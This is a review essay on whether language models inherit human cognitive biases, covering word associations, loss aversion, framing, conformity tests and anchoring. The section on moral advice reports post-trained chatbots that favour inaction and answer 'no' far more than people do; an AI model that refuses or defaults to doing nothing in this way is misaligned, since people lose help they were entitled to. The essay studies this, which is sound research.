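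Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan used word vectors in 2017 to look for human attitudes in text. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, which infers people's attitudes from how quickly they respond to words. *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) describes their version, which uses two sets of target words, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant words ("health", "love") and unpleasant words ("war", "death"). The score for a target word is its average similarity to the pleasant words minus its average similarity to the unpleasant ones. If flowers score higher than insects, the text associates flowers with pleasant things.

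According to *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019), one set of word vectors came from a collection of 840 billion words. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) reports that such vectors consistently reproduced the biases that the Implicit Association Test finds in people. Caliskan and colleagues concluded that text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases", including harmless ones about insects, harmful ones about race, and some that reflect how many women work in each career.

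Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, explains why a model would learn definitions, social patterns and stereotypes in the same way. A nurse works in healthcare by definition. A nurse is also likely to wear blue at work and a dress to a formal occasion, but only because of how society happens to be. It would be wrong to assume at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. Pretraining gives a model no basis for telling these regularities apart, because each helps it predict the next word. Resnik writes about harmful social bias, but the argument applies to any association, whatever the reason the words occur together.

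*Associative Judgment and Vector Space Semantics* (Bhatia, 2017) showed that the same associations can produce errors of judgment. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. People commit the conjunction fallacy by judging her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Bhatia averaged the vectors of the words in Linda's description, did the same for each possible answer, and measured how close each answer was to the description. He used three sets of vectors, trained mostly on news articles. With all three, "feminist" came first, "feminist bank teller" second and "bank teller" last, the same order that people give.

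The vectors also matched some finer details of people's judgments. People make a smaller error with "feminist social worker", because social work already suits Linda. They also favour "feminist bank teller" over "bank teller who wears socks", although nearly everyone wears socks. To get problems that no psychologist had designed, Bhatia asked 50 people to invent descriptions and occupations, and put the resulting 82 problems to 300 others. The vectors accounted for a little over half of the variation in the 300 people's answers, and for between 4 and 38 per cent on older sets of problems.

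Part of this success comes from the method, which averages the two halves of an answer. If one half is close to the description and the other is far from it, the average will usually fall in between, so averaging almost guarantees the fallacy. The text supplied the knowledge that "feminist" is close to "outspoken" and "justice" while "teller" is not. Bhatia's result therefore shows that text contains enough association to mislead a judge who relies on it. A language model also takes account of word order and can follow an argument, so it may not rely on association in the same way.

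Word associations are a plausible route for stereotyping, the conjunction fallacy, belief bias, attribute framing and base-rate neglect. In an example of base-rate neglect, people who hear that Jack likes carpentry and mathematical puzzles judge him about equally likely to be an engineer whether his group of 100 contains 30 engineers or 70. Word associations can also pass on the effects of feelings. Many people find insects disgusting, and word vectors reflect that dislike although the model feels no disgust.

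### Records of what people chose

People also write about their decisions. A café owner posts that she kept the business open for another year because she had already put £40,000 into it. A guitarist asks far more for his old guitar than he would pay for the same one in a shop. A model that learns to continue such posts learns what people in those situations tend to do, and it can learn this without learning why. In principle, a model could pick up any bias that shows in people's choices this way, including the sunk-cost fallacy, the endowment effect and loss aversion.

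Such a bias would be difficult to remove from the data. Developers can counter a stereotype about nurses by adding text about male nurses, but *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out that cognitive biases are pervasive in language and that someone would first have to decide what the corrected version should be.

Yechiam and Tarabeih tested how readily models copy reported choices. They invented two currencies, the Tenit and the Tana, so that no training text could contain an opinion about them. They told OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model Qwen2.5-72B that the currencies had exactly the same value but that people had preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas, and so on. They swapped the currencies' names in half of the runs. The model then chose between a guaranteed payment in one currency and a lottery that paid either 10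 Tenits or 10 Tanas. Because the currencies had equal value, the lottery was always worth 10 units of either one.

When the certain payment was also 10, the human preference appeared in 37.5 per cent of the runs, which took the payment in the favoured currency but not in the other. When the payment was only 5, following that preference meant giving up half the money, and 17 per cent of the runs still followed it.

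There may be some unknown reason for a currency's popularity, so wanting the popular one isn't obviously foolish. Yechiam and Tarabeih therefore ran a second experiment in which people's choices showed no preference for either currency. People had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas and 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas, as they would if they simply wanted more money. The models favoured Tenits about as strongly as before. In every run, GPT-4o treated the choices in its written answer as evidence that people liked Tenits better.

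Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that the models copied behaviour without working out what it implied. But the prompt included a statement, before the list of choices, that people tend to treat the two currencies differently. The models may have taken this as a hint that people value Tenits more. A human reader could reasonably do the same, just as a listener takes a hint from "half full". Repeating the experiment without that statement would show how much of the effect depends on it.

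In a third experiment, the prompt described an imaginary study of coin tosses that could win $6 or lose between $2 and $7. In some runs, most people in the study had refused to risk $5 to win $6. In others, most had agreed to risk even $6. Qwen's average λ was 1.74 after the first description and about 0.93 after the second. GPT-4o's averages were about 1.24 and 1.07. Whether the imaginary study had 10,583 participants or 43 made no significant difference, although a 60 per cent majority among 43 people could easily be chance.

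### Descriptions of biases

Textbooks, papers and magazine articles describe biases explicitly. A model trained on them might learn only that people give losses extra weight, which is knowledge and not a bias, or it might learn to give losses extra weight in its own answers. A model could in this way learn any bias that psychologists have named, even one attributed to a physical state such as hunger. Accounts of the disputed Israeli parole study link judges' hunger to harsh rulings, so a model could learn to associate the two even though it doesn't get hungry.

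In their final experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih put three real papers about loss aversion in the prompt. Two were meta-analyses, one by Brown and colleagues, which found an average λ of 1.96, and one by Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, which found an average of 1.31. In the third, Yechiam and Zeif reanalyzed the part of Brown and colleagues' data in which gains and losses were the same size, and found a λ of only 1.07.

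The model saw one of the three abstracts and then accepted or refused nine coin tosses. Its loss aversion depended on which paper was in the prompt. With Brown and colleagues' abstract, GPT-4o had a λ of 1.79. With Yechiam and Zeif's, it had a λ of 1.04 and accepted about twice as many bets. Walasek and colleagues' abstract produced a result in between. Qwen's values were in the same order but ranged only from 1.17 to 1.05. When the prompt contained the full papers, GPT-4o's λ was 1.52 with Brown and colleagues' and 1.08 with Yechiam and Zeif's. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that papers about a bias can become self-fulfilling prophecies, since the models copied loss aversion even though the papers called it a bias.

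The prompt complicates this interpretation because it told GPT-4o to answer using only the information provided. If GPT-4o followed this instruction, it had little to base its answers on except how the participants behaved, so its answers may reflect the instruction more than an adopted attitude to losses.

The experiment also shows copying from a prompt, which is only indirect evidence of what happens in training. A paper in the prompt is available in full when the model answers, with no other documents to dilute its influence. In pretraining, the same paper is a tiny part of trillions of tokens, and the model learns to predict the paper's sentences, not to behave like its participants. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one with the papers and one without.

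Judging by the runs without a paper, training on such descriptions may have a weaker effect. GPT-4o's training text must have included many statements that losses count about twice as much as gains, yet its λ was only 1.09 when the prompt contained no paper. Even that figure needn't indicate loss aversion. Yechiam and Tarabeih divide the $6 gain by the smallest loss the model refuses and by the largest loss it accepts, then average the two results. A model that weighs gains and losses equally will accept a $5 loss, but may refuse a $6 loss because that bet is worth nothing on average. Its λ is then (6/6 + 6/5)/2, or 1.1. Pretraining may have made GPT-4o loss averse and post-training may have removed the tendency, but the statements in its training text were not enough to leave the finished assistant with a λ of 2.

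### Written signs of emotion

Writers show how they feel by using words such as "dread", adding exclamation marks, or dwelling on what could go wrong. Anxious narrators tend to act differently from cheerful ones, so a model predicts a story better if it detects the narrator's mood and connects it with the choices that usually follow. It doesn't need to feel anything to do this, just as an editor doesn't need to be afraid to notice that a frightened character would have locked the door. In later experiments, researchers look for such representations of emotion inside models.

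A model could learn the effects of mood on risk this way, along with any other bias in which the feeling and the choice appear in the same passage. The passage may not even have to mention the feeling, as in Suri and colleagues' example of the drug.

Emotion might also influence which stories people pass on, and so what text models have to learn from. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, found that ChatGPT shares human preferences for certain types of content. In a transmission chain, each retelling is the source for the next, so small preferences build up. The result shows that a model can pick up what people find worth repeating, but it doesn't show that emotion is the reason.

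By this route, a model may learn people's mistaken beliefs about how emotion affects judgment. Much writing about emotion is fiction, and characters in novels often take reckless risks when they are angry. If novelists exaggerate what anger does to judgment, a model will learn the exaggeration and may show a stronger mood effect than real people do.

### Instructions and ratings

Post-training adds example answers and people's ratings of answers. Raters can pass on a bias they don't show in their own decisions. For example, they may reward cautious advice in situations where they themselves would act. Post-training could pass on preferences for certainty, inaction or agreeable-sounding answers, and it could also create biases that people don't have.

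*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with post-trained versions. One bias it tested was the certainty effect. People tend to prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. When both probabilities are multiplied by four, they tend to prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. The bias score is the change in how often the model makes the choice that the bias would favour.

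The original GPT-3, a base model, scored 0.00 on the certainty effect. A later version trained on instructions scored 0.24, and one also trained on human feedback scored 0.67. Across the same three models, belief bias on invalid arguments rose from 0.04 to 0.55 to 0.65. Instruction training also raised belief bias in two other model families, T5 and Mistral. Results were mixed for the decoy effect, in which adding an obviously inferior product makes people favour the product that beats it.

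A base model can score zero because it isn't really answering the question, so these figures alone don't show that post-training creates biases. In the decoy experiment, the original GPT-3 chose the last product on the list almost every time, whatever the products were. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues then added a few unrelated questions and answers to the prompt to show the models the expected format. Most base models' scores stayed low, but the base version of Mistral went from 0.03 to 0.31 on the certainty effect. Its instruction-trained version had scored 0.29 without the examples. In Mistral at least, the bias was present before post-training but showed up only when the prompt included examples of the format.

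### Pretraining or post-training?

To separate the two stages, Itzhak and colleagues introduced a method in 2025 of swapping instruction data between models. They took two base models with public training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained each separately on Tulu-2, which consists mostly of conversations with an assistant, and on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. They ran each combination with three random seeds, which changed the order of the examples and some of the starting values, for a total of twelve models. Each model's scores on 32 biases, including anchoring, framing, stereotyping and loss aversion, made up its bias profile.

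Models with the same pretraining had more similar bias profiles than models trained on the same instructions, which suggests that the instructions were not the main source of the biases. Itzhak and colleagues measured this similarity with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the members of a group are closer to each other than to outsiders. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by pretraining, 0.028 by instruction data, and 0.014 at random. Changing the random seed sometimes moved the score for a single bias from near zero to a much higher value, but the overall pattern was visible in the averages.

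The training method could have favoured this result. To save money, the team adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. This lighter training might have reduced the effect of the instructions on the model. However, the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained in full.

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the biases originate in pretraining and that later training only modifies them. Pretraining does seem to matter more than the choice of instruction data, but the groups were not very distinct, since even 0.104 is close to zero. OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as training text, so the text may not have caused the difference between them.

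Not all of these biases were human ones. After its original instruction training, OLMo scored −0.13 on the certainty effect and −0.32 on belief bias for valid arguments, the opposite direction from people. T5 scored 0.17 and 0.50. Most of the models kept these directions after the swap, so the difference seems to come from the base models. But OLMo can't have inherited these reversed biases from people.

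Studies of moral advice give stronger evidence for post-training as a source of bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas, then ran two more studies with 474 and 491 people. The models had a stronger omission bias than people, usually favouring doing nothing. An article by 404 Media, *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, gives figures for questions about helping others. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it didn't.

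Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. A model might answer "no" both when asked whether to leave a meeting to help a roommate and when asked whether to stay. In dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, the difference between the two wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 in the four models.

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1: the base model, the chatbot, and Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong biases towards inaction and towards "no". Maier thinks the chatbot learned them from what the company and its users considered good behaviour. Cheung and colleagues claim only "some evidence" for this, which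 is fair for a comparison within one model family. The base model may also have lacked the biases, as the original GPT-3 did, because it was poor at answering questions of this kind.

The bias towards "no" may have little to do with morality. In a yes-or-no question, the word, its position among the options and the verdict it expresses normally change together. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) varied them separately in ten newer models, over 1.35 million trials. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible pull in either direction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pull of 0.91 towards "no" when it answered without extended reasoning. The word itself accounted for 0.70 of this and its position for 0.21, and there was no clear sign of a bias against approving. GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost unbiased on the usual test, but when neutral labels such as A and B replaced "yes"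 and "no", it had a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the models it tested leaned towards answering "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. People who answer surveys tend to lean towards agreement, so a model that simply copied their answers would have leaned towards agreement too.

The findings on pretraining and on chatbots conflict less than they seem to. Itzhak and colleagues studied a whole profile of biases, and they swapped example answers but did not test human ratings. Cheung and colleagues studied two biases in moral advice, one of which people barely show. Pretraining may well determine most of a model's bias profile, while post-training exaggerates or adds a few biases, especially those that raters reward.

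### Limits that people and models share

People and models may share some errors because both learn from a limited sample of the world. Any system that learns this way would make such errors, even if nobody who wrote its training text had made them. This would be a case of convergence, like the similar fins of sharks and dolphins, which both animals have because they swim, although neither inherited them from the other.

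Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, argue that even an excellent statistical learner will be biased if its sample is skewed and it doesn't check where its information came from. If a thousand websites copy one mistaken news report, a learner that counts every copy as separate evidence will become very confident in the mistake, even if none of the writers is biased. On this account, models trust repeated claims too much and neglect base rates for much the same reason that people do. Scholten and colleagues also predict errors in applying group averages to individuals, but they describe this part of the theory as exploratory.

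Critics object that copying from biased language explains too little. It predicts that biased text will produce biased output, but not which biases will appear or why models have some that people lack. This is a fair objection to copying as a complete theory, but it is weaker against the separate routes by which a bias could pass from people to a model, because each route predicts something more specific. For example, if a model learned a bias from people's choices recorded in text, the bias should be strongest in situations that people often write about.

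A bias can also have different causes in people and in models, even when it has the same name. In *Cognitive Biases, Task Complexity, and Result Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Mina, Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues (2025) tested base and instruction-trained models for biases that included primacy and recency, the tendencies to favour what comes first or last. They found that position caused some effects that earlier researchers had attributed to a preference for common words. People show primacy and recency too, and remember the beginning and end of a list best. But a model has the whole list in its prompt when it answers, so forgetting the middle can't explain its biases in quite the same way.

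In principle, researchers could change the training text to test whether a model learned a bias from it or developed the bias because of a limit it shares with people. If the model learned the bias from traces in the text, removing those traces should remove the bias, and reversing them should reverse it. If the bias comes from a shared limit, it should survive both changes. This test would require pretraining a model more than once, which Itzhak and colleagues ruled out as too costly.

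### Why the cause of a bias doesn't settle whether text can carry it

A bias caused by emotion can still leave a trace in text, because what causes a bias in people is separate from how well text can carry it. Text carries a bias better when people often write down the cue and the biased response together, when the response reliably follows the cue, and when little other text points the opposite way.

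A bias with an emotional cause can therefore be easy to transmit, as the effects of regret may be, while one with an associative cause can be hard to transmit. Anchoring could be hard to transmit because people seldom notice, and so seldom write, that an irrelevant number influenced their estimate. The influence of a number spun on a wheel of fortune, for example, may hardly appear in text outside the psychology literature. The influence of an asking price appears far more, since the price and the buyer's reply are often on the same page.

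The sorting depends on feelings and bodily states leaving weaker traces in text than associations do, and researchers could check this before testing a model. OLMo's pretraining text is public, so they could search it for passages in which someone faces a possible loss, count how often the person refuses the risk, and use the count to predict how loss averse the model will be. Without such a measurement, explaining a model's bias by saying that it must have left a trace in the text would be circular.

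## Telling a bias from knowledge of the experiment

Psychologists have published the disease problem, the Linda problem and the wheel of fortune many times, usually with people's answers and an explanation of the mistake. A researcher who tests a model on one of these problems therefore has to worry about contamination, which occurs when the training text includes the experiment or its known result.

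A model that reproduces a famous human result may have the bias, may be recalling the study, or may be imitating a participant. If it has the bias, the effect should also appear on unpublished problems, even when nothing suggests a psychology experiment. If it is recalling the study, the effect should disappear once the researcher changes the content. If it is imitating a participant, the effect could persist with new content, because the model may have learned roughly how participants behave in such experiments, but the effect should disappear when the problem no longer looks like an experiment.

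### Recognising a famous problem

Suri and colleagues planned to give ChatGPT the original Linda problem, and in early trials it consistently committed the conjunction fallacy. The day after Suri described this in a widely read social media post, ChatGPT answered correctly. Suri and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have been responsible, but the cause is unknown. OpenAI could have corrected this one answer or released an unrelated update that happened to help.

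The team then wrote a new problem, in which a woman with long hair and a colourful coat is reading in the corner of a café. ChatGPT had to say whether she was more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. It chose the second answer, which can't be more likely than the first, in 18 of 20 trials, and 10 of 20 people did the same. So a model may get the Linda problem right and still commit the fallacy on other problems. Contamination can hide a bias as well as create the appearance of one, because textbooks print the right answer too.

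In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that when a model reproduces a known human result, its behaviour alone can't show whether it is acting like a person or repeating the literature. They were criticising a study by Ashery and colleagues in which pairs of models earned points for choosing the same word, and whole populations settled on a shared one. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it reminded them of any theory in social science. Most identified it as a coordination game and could state the best move after a successful round. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the game with unusual symbols would help, since its structure would remain recognisable.

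Ashery and colleagues replied in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the concern is important and may hinder some experiments, but doesn't rule out studying behaviour that models develop among themselves. The criticism also has a gap, because a model that can name a game when asked hasn't necessarily used that knowledge while playing. Barrie and Törnberg acknowledge that people can be contaminated too, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games.

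Language models often recognise the purpose of an experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) examined 576 studies that used language models to simulate social behaviour. Six recent models, given only the instructions from each study, identified its purpose in 65.2 per cent of cases. Older models did so in 50.8 per cent of cases in a pilot, but the pilot covered a different and much smaller set of papers. Recognition varied widely by topic, at about 43 per cent for studies of cognitive bias in social settings and about 84 per cent for studies of conformity.

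Researchers sometimes tell the model directly to show a bias. In one study of fake news, the prompt included the line "As humans often exhibit confirmation bias, you should demonstrate a similar tendency". When *The PIMMUR Principles* reran the study without that instruction, the share of simulated people who ended up believing the news fell from 56 to 33 per cent.

### PsyAgentBench

The most direct attempt to separate these explanations is PsyAgentBench, a set of classic psychology experiments that Bose (2026) adapted for language models in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*. Bose either named the experiment in the prompt, for example by calling the task a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, or presented the same task as a routine exercise. Bose also varied the content, using either the textbook original or an invented equivalent, such as a logistics failure in place of the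 disease.

Bose also varied the persona, a sentence at the start of the prompt that describes the model's character. An agreeable persona was warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony, while a sceptical one was independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing. Some trials had no persona. Bose ran each combination of conditions with 20 random seeds and 8 to 12 items. The released data contains 41,904 trials from seven experiments, two of which did not work as intended.

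The table gives the results without a persona for gpt-oss-120B, a model from OpenAI that anyone can download. The anchoring index is the difference between estimates after a high and a low anchor, divided by the difference between the anchors. It is 0 if the anchor has no effect and 1 if estimates move as far as the anchor does. The framing score is the share of choices that go to the certain option when the problem describes gains, minus the share when it describes losses. The sunk-cost score is the increase in decisions to continue a project when the prompt mentions earlier spending. The human figures come from older studies of people.

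| Measure | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% | about 37% |
| Anchoring index | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.951 | 1.010 | about 0.49 |
| Framing | 0.020 | 0.619 | 0.019 | 0.787 | about 0.50 |
| Sunk cost | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | about 0.35 |
| Refusals, minimal groups | 14.4% | 23.8% | 19.4% | 10.0% | no figure |

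In Asch's experiment, a participant says which of three lines matches a fourth, after several people secretly working with the experimenter have all given the same wrong answer. The model followed the group only when Bose named the experiment, and then it did so more than twice as often as people do. It wrote down the correct line before choosing the group's answer instead, so it hadn't simply misjudged the lengths. Some of the effect survived when Bose replaced the lines with strings of symbols, so recall of Asch's study can't be the whole explanation, and the idea that the model was acting fits the results better.

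A simpler possibility, though, is that the model took the word "conformity" in the experiment's name as an instruction to conform. Bose suggests testing this by giving a task the wrong name, for example by calling the conformity task a study of anchoring, but has not yet done so.

Two of Meta's Llama models took the same conformity test, and they followed the group less than 1 per cent of the time even when Bose named the test. When Bose both named the test and used the agreeable persona, the larger Llama conformed in 46.2 per cent of trials with lines but only 3.8 per cent with symbols, which looks like recall of one famous study. Under the same conditions, gpt-oss-120B conformed in 96.7 per cent of trials with lines and 85.8 per cent with symbols, so the two models may have been conforming for different reasons.

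Anchoring depended on whether the model knew the answer, and naming the experiment made little difference. On general-knowledge questions, the anchor had no effect under any persona. On invented quantities, gpt-oss-120B roughly repeated the anchor. Bose notes that this may be sensible, because the model has no other number to base an estimate on. People usually know a little about the quantity and move their estimates part of the way toward the anchor, but Bose did not test questions whose answers the model partly knows. Confidence may matter more than knowledge, since Owusu and Feldman (2026) found that confident models resisted anchors even when their answers were wrong.

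In the framing experiment, when Bose did not name the experiment, the model nearly always took the certain option, so framing had almost no effect. When Bose named it, the model took the certain option 99.4 per cent of the time when the textbook problem was framed as gains and 37.5 per cent when it was framed as losses. The effect was larger on the invented problem than on the textbook one, whereas a model reciting the published percentages would be expected to show the reverse. The model may instead have learned what framing experiments usually find.

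A strong preference for certainty could also have hidden a weaker framing effect in the unnamed version. The sceptical persona is a partial check, because with it the model chose the certain option only around half the time. The framing score in the unnamed version was still only 0.037 on the textbook problem, and it was −0.144 on the invented one, where the effect ran opposite to people's. When the experiment was named, the persona reversed the effect on both problems, to −0.319 and −0.456.

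The sunk-cost score never exceeded 0.019 in either direction, whatever the persona, name or content. This was an easy test, however, because the prompts stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was more cost-effective.

In minimal-group experiments, people divide points between members of groups based on trivial differences, such as preferring Klee's paintings to Kandinsky's, and tend to favour their own group. Without a persona, the model often refused to divide the points, but with either persona it refused in at most 4.4 per cent of trials. It showed some favouritism when it answered the named version, but the answers that remain after many refusals may not be typical. Bose nearly missed the refusals because the software that sorted the answers looked for straight apostrophes and the model wrote curly ones.

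The two failed experiments show other ways a test designed for people can go wrong. In one, about returning favours, the agreeable persona granted every request and the sceptical persona almost none, whether or not anyone had done it a favour first. The other tested whether people overestimate how many others share their opinions. That test requires a varied population, but repeated runs of one model differ much less than people do.

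Apart from conformity, all these results come from one model. Each experiment had only one textbook scenario and one invented scenario, so a difference between them may come from those particular stories. The personas are hard to read as personalities, since telling a model that it is comfortable disagreeing comes close to telling it not to conform. Bose wrote the invented content to have little in common with likely training text, but could not check that text. The experiments show that at least one model can produce conformity and framing effects when cued, while showing almost none of either in the unnamed versions.

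### How much depends on the set-up

New content doesn't help much if the result depends on one choice of wording. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested language models for anchoring under 2,430 specifications, any of which a researcher could have defended. The specifications combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the likely answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five estimation questions, and two rules for handling extreme answers.

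The anchoring index ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. The usual human range is 0.3 to 0.6. Someone could therefore choose specifications that showed human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring. They could also report that three models from different companies agreed, without mentioning the models that disagreed.

Part of this spread probably reflects real differences. Models may vary in how strongly they anchor, and how the number is presented may affect them as it does people. Vaccaro offers the exercise as an illustration and takes no position on whether models have the bias. The exercise is a good reason to distrust a single anchoring result, but it doesn't show that anchoring in models is random.

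Vaccaro's remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses, models, prompts and analysis before collecting data. Horton and colleagues object that this makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost is why preregistration is needed, since a researcher can quietly try hundreds of prompts and publish only one. Researchers could still search first and preregister afterwards, so Vaccaro's template also asks how many prompts and models they tried beforehand.

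Such choices are an ordinary part of designing a test. Suri and colleagues wanted ChatGPT to estimate how many books someone owned, and tried several cities and professions before settling on a bartender in Memphis. When the person lived in Boston, for instance, ChatGPT cited the city's universities as a reason to expect more books. The team reported these trials, so readers can judge how much the final wording might have affected the result.

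Running one prompt 10,000 times gives a precise answer about that prompt, but doesn't show how much the answer depends on the wording. As Bose describes it, Pagliaro's *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2026) tested eleven biases in eight models and separated the uncertainty due to random variation from that due to the prompt's phrasing. Phrasing contributed more for most of the biases. Many effects were statistically significant when the analysis used individual trials, but not under a stricter test that compared prompt variants.

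Rewording a question can also make models' answers differ from people's where they had matched before. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reworded moral scenarios and found that the models' answers did not consistently stay close to human ones. This was true even of Centaur, the version of Llama trained on psychology experiments, although its answers correlated better with people's than those of two older OpenAI models did.

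### A checklist for experiments on models

An experiment gives stronger evidence about an inherited bias if it meets these conditions:

- It uses new content and doesn't name the bias. The content should still give the model something to reason from, since an anchor may be the only evidence about an invented quantity.
- It uses several wordings, and the researchers report the results for all of them.
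- People answer the same new problems. If the model shows no effect, the researchers can then tell whether the problem produces one in people.
- It includes a base model where possible. Post-training teaches a model to do what a prompt seems to want, which may include acting like a participant. A base model hasn't had that training, though it may still have learned the published result.
- The researchers count refusals separately in each condition. If a model refuses more often in one condition than another, comparing only its remaining answers can create a difference or conceal one.

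## Anchoring

Anchoring is the clearest test of whether a model can pick up an associative bias from text, because no leading explanation of it involves an emotion or the body. It is also easy to measure with the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or about 0.36.

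### The bartender's books

Suri and colleagues asked ChatGPT to think of a random number, either between 10 and 20 or between 100 and 200. They then asked it whether John, a bartender in Memphis, had more or fewer books than that in his house, and to estimate exactly how many he had. They ran each version 30 times, always in a new chat, and put nearly the same questions to 60 people in the United States. They also ran each version five times on GPT-4.

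| | Mean estimate after 10–20 | Mean estimate after 100–200 | Approximate anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 20.83 | 105.97 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4 | 22.00 | 94.33 | 0.54 |
| People | 22.50 | 80.50 | 0.43 |

For ChatGPT, the calculation is (105.97 − 20.83) ÷ (150 − 15). The anchors of 15 and 150 are approximate. They are the midpoints of the two ranges, but ChatGPT and the human participants each chose their own number. If the average choices were 120 apart instead of 135, the index would be 0.71 for ChatGPT and 0.48 for people.

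Both ChatGPT and the people clearly showed anchoring. ChatGPT's index was higher, but almost all of the difference came from the high-anchor groups, where it was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). People's estimates correlated more strongly with the random number (0.59) than with the number of books in their own homes (0.23).

### Results from more models and questions

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on 100 questions in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*. Sixty of the questions first asked for a comparison, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords. The other forty only mentioned an irrelevant number. For example, a prompt might include the fact that a slot machine had stopped on 114 and then ask how much a pelican weighs.

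On the comparison questions, the average index ranged from 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, to 0.62 for the very small Llama-3.2-1B. GPT-4o scored 0.34. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6. The models' averages are somewhat inflated because Huang and colleagues ignored the sign of the index and counted a shift away from the anchor as anchoring.

The slot-machine remarks affected Llama-3.2-1B on 67.5 per cent of questions, GPT-4o on 12.8 per cent, and the large reasoning model Qwen3-235B on 5 per cent. A number also has little effect on people unless someone asks them to compare something with it, so the larger models are more like people in this respect than the smallest ones are.

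Some models show no anchoring on some tasks. In the pricing task of *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, the anchoring index was about 13 per cent for GPT-4o and 6 per cent for GPT-4.5, while each of the other models gave exactly the same answer whatever the anchor. This variation fits Vaccaro's finding that the index ranged from below 0 to above 1 depending on the model and the set-up.

### How a number in the prompt can change the answer

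A language model turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. If the prompt contains "150", the list for the last token before the answer can therefore carry information about that number. The last layer uses this list to score every possible next token, and a token's probability is proportional to e (about 2.72) raised to the power of its score.

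Suppose a model is estimating how many books John has. Without an anchor, it answers 20 with probability 0.5, 50 with probability 0.3 and 100 with probability 0.2, so its average estimate is 45. If a high anchor adds 1 to the score of "100" and leaves the other scores unchanged, the probabilities become about 0.37, 0.22 and 0.40, and the average estimate rises to 59.

The same push has much less effect on a confident model. If the probabilities started at 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, adding 1 to the score of "100" would raise the average only from about 21 to 22. This would explain why Owusu and Feldman found that confident models resisted anchors even when their answers were wrong, while unconfident models were susceptible even when accurate.

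Pretraining could teach a model to shift its estimates towards a number in the prompt even if no writer had ever shown anchoring. Numbers in the same passage tend to be related. An article that asks whether a bridge will cost more than £40 million rarely gives the cost as £900. A model will therefore predict text better if it favours numbers close to those already in the passage. It would then be learning from a sensible habit of writers, and would make an error only when it applied that habit to an irrelevant number, such as one from a slot machine.

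### Evidence from inside the models

Valencia-Clavijo (2025, *Anchors in the Machine*) observed the shift in probabilities directly in six small, older models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, none of them trained to follow instructions. The prompts mentioned a random number, either 10 or 65, and asked, for instance, what percentage of United Nations members are Asian. Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability of each answer from 0 to 100 per cent, then averaged the answers, weighting each by its probability.

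Higher anchors usually raised this average. The typical shift was 7.17 percentage points (an index of about 0.13), compared with 20 points in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. The questions differed, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. The shifts mostly kept their direction when Valencia-Clavijo used other pairs of anchors 55 points apart, such as 15 and 70.

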